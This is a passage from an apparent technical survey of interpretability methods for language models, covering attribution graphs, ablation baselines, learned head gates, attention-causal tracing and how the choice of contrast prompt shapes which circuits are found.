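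Other heads specialised in certain kinds of text. The most important heads for addition problems were among the least important on web text, and a few heads were active for addition but not subtraction, or the reverse. The heads that mattered for code differed from those that mattered for Russian, Italian and Spanish. The weights of some of these heads provide evidence for their specialisation that does not depend on the proximity formula. When the researchers decomposed the matrices that determine what a head can write, they found that the code heads promoted tokens such as "iOS" and "Xcode", and the non-English heads promoted tokens from several languages.

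At the first full stop in a text, nearly all layers between the first few and the last few contributed almost nothing, and later tokens used that position in much the same way as the special marker at the beginning of the text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". It would have been hard to anticipate this finding when designing a contrast.

### Attribution graphs

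Attention heads, MLPs and most individual neurons do many unrelated jobs on different texts, so a graph made of them shows where information travels but often not what it is. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore build graphs from learned features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active if its input exceeds a threshold. It can then write to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

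$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where the matrices $W_{\text{dec}}$ hold the vectors that the features write. Training reduces the squared error between the imitation and the real output, and a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. It leaves a normalised error of 21.7%.

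Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but with different transcoders and prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.

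The researchers then make the match exact for the prompt under study. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values, and at every layer and token they add an error node containing whatever the features failed to reproduce. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the exact match to these error nodes. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the match holds only for the given input, because the errors would differ on any other.

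With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum over earlier nodes. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ collects all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads, leaving out routes through other features. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 2 and nothing else does, the input is 5. The graph contains such edges for every active feature, along with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the output logits. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

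Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let $N$ be the matrix of rescaled weights. The influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them, of any length:

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", the path through both has a strength of 0.3. Unlike the local shares in information flow routes, path strength shrinks as a path passes through minor contributors. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of about 500. Because the measure discards signs, a feature that works against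 the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

People then read the pruned graph and group related features by hand into "supernodes". The published diagrams often leave out necessary but "boring" features of the graph, such as one that marks an addition prompt as a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one way to remove these automatically could be to compare related prompts and discard the features they all share. This would reintroduce a contrast between prompts at the last step.

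### Testing a graph by intervention

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas.

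The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from the graph of a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Although the graph came from a single prompt, this test is a form of patching because it uses activations from a second prompt that differs only in the city.

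In another case, the model completed a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The graph contained features for that word at the line break, before the second line began. Changing the features there altered the probability of the final word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced the Texas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California activations to ten times their original value. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. Such large changes are common in this work because setting a feature to zero often has too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism,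 so a correct graph may still give a poor estimate of how much a feature matters.

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. The usual procedure fixes the attention patterns and the MLP outputs within the chosen range of layers. Suppressing a feature then changes its direct targets almost exactly as the edge weights predict, since both follow from the same linear connections. Indirect effects are the informative part of the test. If A activates B and B activates C, A's effect on B is nearly certain to match the graph, but A's effect on C could contradict it.

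Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the source feature. Influence also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges to the logits did, which is evidence that indirect paths matter. The researchers then compared the effects of broader disturbances in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a long path through the graph is less reliable than a short one.

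Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, found a much larger gap between influence and the power to redirect an answer. They tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Austin" to prompts about 49 other states by suppressing features from the original prompt and amplifying features from the Dallas graph. They selected the features in four ways:

| Features swapped | Answers redirected, out of 49 |
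|---|---|
| Automatic groups with a shared concept | 40 |
| Dallas groups labelled by people | 38 |
| Features with the highest influence | 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

The high-influence features failed even though their combined influence was greater than that of the automatic groups. A likely reason is that the swap is a contrastive test. A feature that prepares the model to name some capital can have a large influence on all 50 prompts, but exchanging it cannot turn one capital into another. The result shows that ranking features by influence is a poor guide to which ones select the particular answer, not that high-influence features are unimportant. On prompts about painters, even the concept groups redirected only 18.9% of answers, compared with 7.1% for the high-influence features.

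### Missing attention, errors and silent features

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One major obstacle is that the graphs show what information an attention head moved, but not why it attended to that position. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't explain why the head attended there. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct.

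Hanna and colleagues note that later work has added sparse features for attention to address this problem. ACC++, a single-run method from Franco and colleagues, instead traces the signals that determine where heads attend.

Error nodes can hide a mechanism completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) produced a controlled version of this problem by editing one fact in a model's weights and then building graphs with the original transcoder. On prompts about that fact, error nodes absorbed the computation that the features no longer captured. The replacement score, which is the fraction of influence from prompt to output that travels entirely through features, fell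 by a median of about 0.3. The completeness score, which gives partial credit to paths that run only partly through features, fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed appreciably on prompts about other facts.

A third difficulty is that the graphs include only active features, since an inactive feature contributes nothing to trace. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the inactivity of these features is part of the explanation, but a standard graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and they expect such paired prompts to be important for many future analyses.

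The graph also depends on the output it starts from. Most graphs start from the logit of a token, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) starts from a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the residual stream. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the probe's score from 103 to 41 without changing the next token. Removing the features found only in the token's graph changed the next token every time and left the probe's score at 102. A trace that starts from a token can therefore omit a concept that the model represents strongly, because that concept did not contribute to the token. The separation was less clean elsewhere. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph hardly changed the probe's score.

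Despite these limits, use of the graphs has spread quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the method, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations published replications and extensions. The library described in *circuit-tracer* handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers tools for training the transcoders as well. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to an image generator. Its transcoders balanced accuracy against the number of active features as well as, or slightly better than, sparse autoencoders, an older way of extracting features.

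### Contribution and cause

Papers that use these graphs often describe them as causal. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the edges as "causal contributions between nodes". In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call the circuits they found in Gemma-3-4B genuine causal mechanisms. They tested these circuits with interventions on a version of the model that had transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the results show how that version responds, and the original model might respond differently.

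Lindsey and colleagues make a weaker claim. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and say the most important check is how interventions affect the original model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise counts a graph as a finding only after an intervention, because two mechanisms can produce the same outputs in every test and still work differently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds that, besides imitating each MLP well, the replacement model as a whole should make the same predictions as the original and respond to perturbations in the same way.

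A score is a causal effect if some intervention would produce it, and the methods differ by this standard. Direct logit attribution meets it in a narrow sense. Deleting a component's vector from the final sum, while leaving everything else unchanged, including the normalisation scale, lowers the logit by exactly the component's score. An edge in an attribution graph has a similar meaning. Setting the source feature to zero, with attention, normalisation and all other features held fixed, changes the target's input by exactly the edge weight. Hanna and colleagues correctly call these direct effects exact under those conditions.

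The conditions rarely hold when someone removes a component from a running model. In the "say Austin" example, the "say a capital" feature supplied 2 of the 5 units of input, or 40%. If the target becomes active only at an input of 4 or more, removing that feature leaves 3 and switches the target off. If the threshold is 2, the target stays on at a lower level. The share is 40% in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to predict the effect of the removal.

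The shares in information flow routes measure how closely each vector resembles the sum, so they do not correspond to the effect of any removal, even a narrowly defined one. For example, the vectors (8, 4), (−5, −3) and (1, 1) add up to (4, 2). The formula gives (8, 4) a share of zero because it overshoots the sum, and (−5, −3) a share of zero because it points the other way, so (1, 1) gets all the credit. Yet deleting (8, 4) would reverse the sum to (−4, −2). A large contributor can look quite unlike the total if other vectors partly cancel it.

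Defenders of tracing can reply that it describes the computation the model performed. It follows the vectors the model added, weighted by the model's own attention, whereas patching creates a mixed state that neither prompt would produce. Ferrando and Voita also point out that later components can compensate for a patch, which distorts its measured effect. Their method avoids this problem because it makes no interventions.

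The reply is strong for the vectors, but it does not extend to the importance ranking, because the researchers chose the distance measure and a different one would rank the same vectors differently. It is weaker still for attribution graphs, because their features belong to a separately trained network. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. A graph built from a cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does use such a chain, the shorter, more readable graph misrepresents it.

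Backup heads can make an accurate trace and an accurate intervention give different numbers, because the trace measures what a head contributed to the answer, while the intervention measures how much the answer depended on that head. Suppose a name mover adds 3 points to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 2 points only when the name mover is missing. A trace of the normal run shows a contribution of 3 from the name mover and 0 from the backup head. Removing the name mover lowers the logit difference by only 1, because the backup head then adds 2.

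## Removal tests that need no second prompt

Removing the name mover in the last example is an intervention, but it needs no second prompt, so it doesn't fit neatly into either family. Several methods similarly disable part of the model and measure what changes. They replace that part's activations with zeros, averages, noise or a learned value instead of activations from a contrast prompt.

### What to put in a component's place

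Ablating a component means replacing its output with another vector, and the result depends on which vector is used. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual choices and propose a new one, optimal ablation. Zero ablation needs no data, while the other three methods below use a dataset of prompts for one task.

| Method | Replacement value | What it preserves |
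|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The zero vector | Nothing, not even the component's average output |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over the dataset | Whatever the component outputs on all the prompts alike |
| Resample ablation | Its output on a random prompt from the dataset | A realistic output, but with another prompt's details |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the model's predictions least | Whatever constant signal later components work best with |

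Let $P(x)$ be the model's output distribution on prompt $x$, and $P_a(x)$ the distribution after setting the component to $a$. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{KL}\big(P(x) \,\|\, P_a(x)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the dataset. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

These four values don't depend on the prompt under study, so they can't carry information about it. Activations from a contrast prompt can carry such information, because the contrast prompt usually shares most of its words with the clean one.

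Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives conflicting signals. An appendix to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* illustrates the difference with a classifier that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component instead has its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the divergence is infinite.

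Optimal ablation never causes more average loss over the dataset than the other three methods. Zero and the mean are constants, and $a^*$ is by definition the constant with the lowest average loss. The loss from a random value is an average of the losses from constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss from $a^*$. Since none of these values carries information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute any extra loss from the other methods to spoofing.

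By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the damage in an ordinary ablation. For the median component on IOI in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from contrast prompts that replace all the names, and found rank correlations of 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

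The replacement value can also change where a mechanism appears to be. Li and Janson studied this in GPT-2 XL, using facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. An earlier method adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, then restores the clean outputs of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Replacing the subject with an optimal constant instead localized the recovery much more sharply on the same prompts. With noise, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

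Optimal ablation does not combine directly with ACDC or edge attribution patching because the best constants depend on what else is ablated, and learning new ones for every candidate circuit would take too long. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues learn one vector for each component in advance and use them as the contrast activations. In the EAP formula, the learned vector $a^*_u$ replaces $z'_u$ and nothing else changes.

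Li and Janson instead learn the constants and the circuit together, with a trainable probability for keeping each edge. At 1,000 edges, their best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower KL divergence than the best one under contrast-prompt ablation, and 88% lower than the best one under resample ablation. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested. However, a constant chosen to minimise damage might also help the remaining components solve the task through a mechanism the full model never uses. Li and Janson acknowledge this problem but doubt that models have many dormant mechanisms for complex tasks.

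### Learned gates

Ablating heads one at a time reveals little about heads that can substitute for one another. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) therefore adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and train the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible, while keeping the model's weights fixed. A gate of 0 zero-ablates the head. The method needs only ordinary task text, so it also works on long answers such as worked solutions to maths problems, for which matched contrast prompts would be hard to write.

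Training opens the gates of helpful heads and closes those of harmful ones, but the gate of an irrelevant head could end up anywhere. After a first fit, Nam and colleagues therefore continue training twice from the same starting point, with a small push towards open gates in one run and towards closed gates in the other.

| Role of the head | Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed closed | Effect of ablation |
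|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Near 1 | Near 1 | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Near 0 | Near 0 | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 | Little change |

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and toggling individual heads changed performance in the predicted directions. But a head's role often depended on the random seed. On syntax problems, only 0.7% to 1.5% of heads were facilitating in all ten fits, while 68% to 73% were facilitating in at least one. On maths problems, 18% to 38% were facilitating in all ten. They conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads that can each perform the task. Any single fit finds one such set, so labelling a head "irrelevant" means only that the heads left open in that fit were enough without it.

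Like other exhaustive accounts, the method also fails to separate general-purpose parts from specific ones. Suppose a prompt gives ten pairs of antonyms and then a new word. Some heads detect from the examples that the task is to find an antonym, while others produce the antonym, and both kinds contribute to the answer.

To separate them, Nam and colleagues developed a contrastive variant that trains the gates to preserve performance on one dataset and destroy it on another. One dataset presented tasks mainly through examples, the other through a written instruction with a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, gates trained to preserve performance on example prompts reduced accuracy on those prompts from 98% to 92% and on instruction prompts from 98% to 0%. Gates trained to preserve performance on instruction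 prompts worked less cleanly, reducing accuracy to 0% on example prompts but also to 21% on instruction prompts. Because this variant contrasts whole datasets, individual prompts need no matching partners and their tokens need not line up.

### Noise instead of contrast activations

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, also learn a weight for each component, but they mix its output with random noise rather than shrinking it towards zero. If $h_i$ is the output of head $i$, the model receives

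$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise. The noise has the mean and variance of the head's outputs on the current batch of prompts. At $\lambda_i = 0$, the head outputs pure noise centred on its average, so the replacement lies somewhere between mean and resample ablation.

One term in the training loss keeps the noisy model's predictions close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence. Another penalises the information that passes through the components, which pushes their weights down. The components whose weights stay highest form the circuit. A version for edges gives each edge its own weight.

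IBCircuit, which needs no contrast prompt, recovered the known heads on IOI better than ACDC and attribution patching. ACDC did better on the greater-than task, where small circuits built from IBCircuit's heads also gave worse predictions. Bian and colleagues suggest that the task's many correct answers make the weights harder to learn. When they selected edges instead of heads, their circuits outperformed those from ACDC and EAP on both tasks.

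The method searches for circuits without contrast prompts, but its reported success still depends on such prompts. To test a finished circuit, Bian and colleagues replaced everything outside it with activations from contrast prompts, which had other names or a start year ending in 01.

### Finding what drives an attention head

Exhaustive tracing is particularly poor at explaining why a head attends where it does. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) note that most earlier heads write something into a later head's queries and keys. Simple inspection would therefore count almost all of them as contributors, without showing which ones matter.

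They narrow the list by breaking down the attention score. Let $x_d$ be the residual stream at the destination, the position doing the attending, and $x_s$ the residual stream at the source, the position it attends to. Leaving aside some details of normalisation and position encoding, the score before the softmax is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$, where $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$:

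$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

A term is large and positive when the destination has a strong component along $u_k$ and the source has a matching one along $v_k$. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs of directions. Franco and Crovella found that, for two given tokens, 20 or fewer of these pairs usually accounted for the score, and often only two or three did.

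*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, by Franco and Crovella (2025), turned the idea into a method called ACC. It looks for a small set of earlier components and a small set of directions such that the head would not have attended to the source if those components had not written in those directions. Their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* explains that ACC uses a linear substitute because the softmax makes this hard to compute exactly. The substitute is the score for the source minus the average score for the other tokens.

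Franco and colleagues replaced this substitute with the actual softmax in ACC++, the single-run method mentioned earlier. For each head and pair of tokens, it takes four steps:

1. Choose a head that attends strongly from a destination to a source, and set a threshold $\tau$ for the attention weight.
2. Write the residual stream at the destination as the sum of all earlier components' outputs.
3. Project each of these outputs onto each of the head's directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is one candidate signal.
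4. Score the candidates with integrated gradients, then remove them from the highest score down, recomputing the attention weight each time, until it falls below $\tau$.

The removed candidates become the edges into the head. The procedure then repeats for the source side, removing each candidate from all source positions at once because the positions compete for attention. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, pairing each of the 143 earlier components and the embedding with each of 64 directions gives about 9,200 candidates per side. Each removal recalculates one head's attention from saved activations, so it requires no further runs of the model.

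For the scoring step, let $C_{ij}$ be the amount that candidate $i$ adds to the score of source position $j$. Integrated gradients follows the scores along a straight line from zero to their actual values. If $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on position $j$ at point $t$ on this line, the candidate's score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\, p_j(t)\Big)\, dt$$

The term in brackets is the amount the candidate adds to the source's score minus its weighted average over all positions. A hypothetical head that chooses between three tokens and attends to "Mary" shows the consequence:

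| Candidate | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to "store" | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.63 |

The attention weight on "Mary" is 0.96. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5. Removing A lowers the weight to 0.58, and removing C as well lowers it to 0.33, so the search stops with A and C. B contributes twice as much to Mary's score as C does, but it raises all three scores equally, so it has no effect on where the head attends. ACC++ thus compares the token that received attention with those that could have received it, using a single prompt.

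Franco and colleagues set $\tau$ to a small multiple of the weight each token would get if the head's attention were uniform. For IOI the multiple is 2.5, which gives a threshold of 0.18 at the last of 14 tokens. They chose the range of multiples from a bend in the distribution of attention weights and describe the rule as a heuristic. A lower threshold produces a larger circuit. The removal is greedy and uses scores computed only once, so the selected set may not be the smallest.

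To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts from components that directly affect a chosen direction in the output, such as the logit of the correct answer, and works backwards through the heads. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. The figures are averages over prompts:

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
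| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

According to Franco and colleagues, ACC's circuits were larger because it selected components and directions separately, which produced less precise signals, and because its linear substitute let in components that had no real effect on attention. The smaller circuits still overlap substantially with those found by patching. In a separate test on IOI, removing or boosting the selected signals in the running model changed its performance far more than doing the same with random signals, even though the residual stream hardly changed direction.

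The trace ends wherever it reaches an MLP, because ACC++ does not explain what caused the MLP to write a signal. Attribution graphs use learned features to trace through MLPs but treat the attention patterns as given, whereas ACC++ explains the attention patterns using only the model's own components.

### Gradients over paraphrases

*Beyond Patching* uses spectral circuit analysis (SCA), which needs neither a contrast prompt nor a removal. The method assumes that a model should use the same mechanism for paraphrases of a prompt, while differences in their wording average out.

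SCA computes the gradient of a task loss with respect to the model's weights, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. For each of 100 task examples, it averages the gradients over five paraphrases. It then groups the weights by layer and type (attention or MLP) and applies singular value decomposition to each group, keeping the main directions that the examples share. A head or MLP matrix ranks high if its group's gradients point the same way across examples and it makes up a large part of the shared directions.

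The method needs no contrast prompt to produce this ranking, but its loss is a logit or probability difference, so it still compares right answers with wrong ones. To evaluate the ranking, the researchers used contrast prompts to patch heads in order of rank and measured how quickly performance declined. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, SCA performed about as well as EAP and EAP-IG or better. On IOI, the top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, so the shared directions seem to hold the useful information.

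SCA can also compare tasks. Nine units, mostly in the first three layers, supported all twelve tasks in the study. Keeping only the main directions of two others, heads 9.1 and 10.7, raised the score on two forms of the greater-than task by 0.32 and 0.40 but lowered the IOI score by 0.50. The drop is consistent with head 10.7's role in the IOI circuit, where it works against the correct name.

### The hidden baseline

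One could object that every method uses a contrast. Removing something means putting another value in its place, so a method without a contrast prompt still has a baseline, though one that is easier to overlook.

The objection is correct for an additive model. In that case, as in the toy model, an exhaustive score is a contrastive effect measured from zero, so the two families of methods differ only in the value they subtract.

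Most of the single-run methods contain such a value. Direct logit attribution compares each component with zero. Applying the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model in effect zero-ablates all the later layers, as Li and Janson point out. The proximity formula in information flow routes compares the length of a state with its length after one vector is deleted, though a change in length need not reflect a change in the output. ACC++ starts its integrated gradients at scores of zero, which means equal attention to every token, and also defines its threshold relative to equal attention.

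Unlike the other methods, SCA does not replace anything, because a gradient measures the response to a very small change around the current weights. Its ranking still depends on the answers in the loss and the selection of paraphrases. Gradients at a single point can also understate a component whose effect has levelled off, the problem that led to EAP-IG.

In a nonlinear model, zero ablation and exhaustive accounting give different results. Suppose two components output 2 and 3, and a later one multiplies them to get 6. Setting either to zero reduces the result to zero, so each has an ablation effect of 6. These effects add up to 12, so no division of the 6 points between the components can match both. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each component 3 points. From a baseline of 1 for both, it gives them 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the difference between 6 and the baseline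 result of 1. Changing the baseline therefore ranks the second component above the first, and neither baseline gives either component its ablation effect of 6. The two methods are therefore equivalent for the final sum of a transformer, with the normalisation scale fixed, but not for a component's total effect through later layers.

Setting a component's output to zero can disrupt later layers even when that output carries no information about the prompt. If the component always adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream, the later layers have learned to work with that vector, and removing it can disrupt them. Zero would be neutral if the model had trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training, because later layers would have learned to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson note, however, that such training changes the model and tends to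 spread the same computation over more components.

Setting activations to zero is easier to defend for the sparse features in attribution graphs, because almost all of them are inactive at any given token. An attention head's output is rarely close to zero.

Mean ablation avoids the problem with constant outputs. If everything after the component is linear, the mean is also the constant that minimizes squared error. In a nonlinear model, it can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a component outputs 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, and a later component squares this value. The result is always 9, so whether the first component outputs 3 or −3 doesn't affect the output. But the mean is 0, so zero and mean ablation both change the result to 0 and make the component look essential. Resample ablation leaves the result at 9, as does optimal ablation, whose best constant is either 3 or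 −3.

One response would be to require replacement values that keep the model in a state it could reach on a real prompt. Li and Janson argue that almost no intervention meets this standard, because the activations inside a model largely determine one another. Changing one while keeping the rest nearly always creates a combination that no prompt would produce. This mismatch matters only if later components respond to it, so Li and Janson concentrate on spoofing. Even then, the optimal constant is neutral only for a particular dataset and loss. For a component that always carries precise information, there may be no neutral constant.

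The families still differ despite this objection, because baselines vary in how much they share with the clean prompt. A zero baseline shares nothing, so general-purpose contributions stay in the score, whereas they cancel with a carefully matched contrast prompt, which shares almost everything. A mean baseline can behave like either one, depending on the dataset. A mean over varied web text retains little that is specific to IOI, but a mean over IOI prompts alone includes the signal that a name should come next, so mean ablation leaves that signal in place. In the toy model, the order head adds 4 points to Mary's lead whenever Mary comes first. Its mean-ablation effect would be 0 if every prompt in the dataset named Mary first, and 4 if half of them named John first.

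## How the choice of contrast changes the circuit

When a contrast prompt shares most of its words with the clean prompt, the model performs mostly the same computation on both, and comparing them cancels whatever is shared. The choice of contrast prompt therefore determines which components can appear in the circuit. The choice of output measure excludes more components, because comparing the correct answer with a foil cancels any effect that raises both answers equally.

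### Changing one property at a time

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the first choice with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations reflect several facts about this prompt, including that it is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Ablating a component can damage the answer if the component deals with any of these. A contrast prompt changes one property and keeps the others:

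| Clean prompt | Contrast prompt | What patching locates |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | Where the model represents the language |
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Where it handles the landmark and recalls facts about it |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Where it determines which fact to recall |

If the model recalls the location the same way in both languages, the components that recall it cancel out in the first row, even though the answer depends on them. They reappear in the second row. In the third row, the two prompts are identical up to "city" and "country", so everything the model computes at the landmark's position cancels exactly.

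The IOI sentence allows finer distinctions. The table below adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list of contrasts to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Contrast | Names in order | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | Mary, John, John | |
| Change the giver | Mary, John, Mary | The identity and position of the correct name |
| Exchange the names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | The identity of the correct name, but not its position |
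| Rename the giver | Mary, John, Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Rename everyone | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

Changing the giver and swapping the two names throughout the prompt both change the correct answer from Mary to John, but they can produce different circuits. Suppose a component signals that the repeated name is the second of the two. If Mary becomes the giver, the first name is now the repeated one, so the component's signal changes. If the names are swapped throughout, the second name is still the repeated one, so the signal stays the same and this contrast doesn't reveal the component.

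Comparing several narrow contrasts can show which part of the prompt each component depends on. In the hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, if the contrast replaces only "Nobel", noising affects both the copying head and the neuron. If it replaces only "Peace", noising affects only the neuron, because the head copies "Nobel" either way. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow contrasts for exploring a model. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

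### The greater-than dispute

Researchers studying the greater-than task still disagree about how much such results depend on the contrast. Hanna and colleagues changed start years such as 1732 to 1701, which made the patched components favour many years that are too early for the original sentence.

The size of this error depends on the original start year. Given 01, a model that spread its probability evenly over all later two-digit years would cover the 98 years from 02 to 99. If the original start year was 80, 79 of these years are wrong and 19 are right, for a probability difference of −0.61. If it was 10, only 9 are wrong and the difference is still 0.82. GPT-2 small mostly favours the first 15 to 20 years after the start, so the contrast lowers the probability difference more than in this idealised case, but the drop is still larger for late start years than for early ones.

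With this contrast, Hanna and colleagues found a circuit of several attention heads and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs turn it into a preference for later years.

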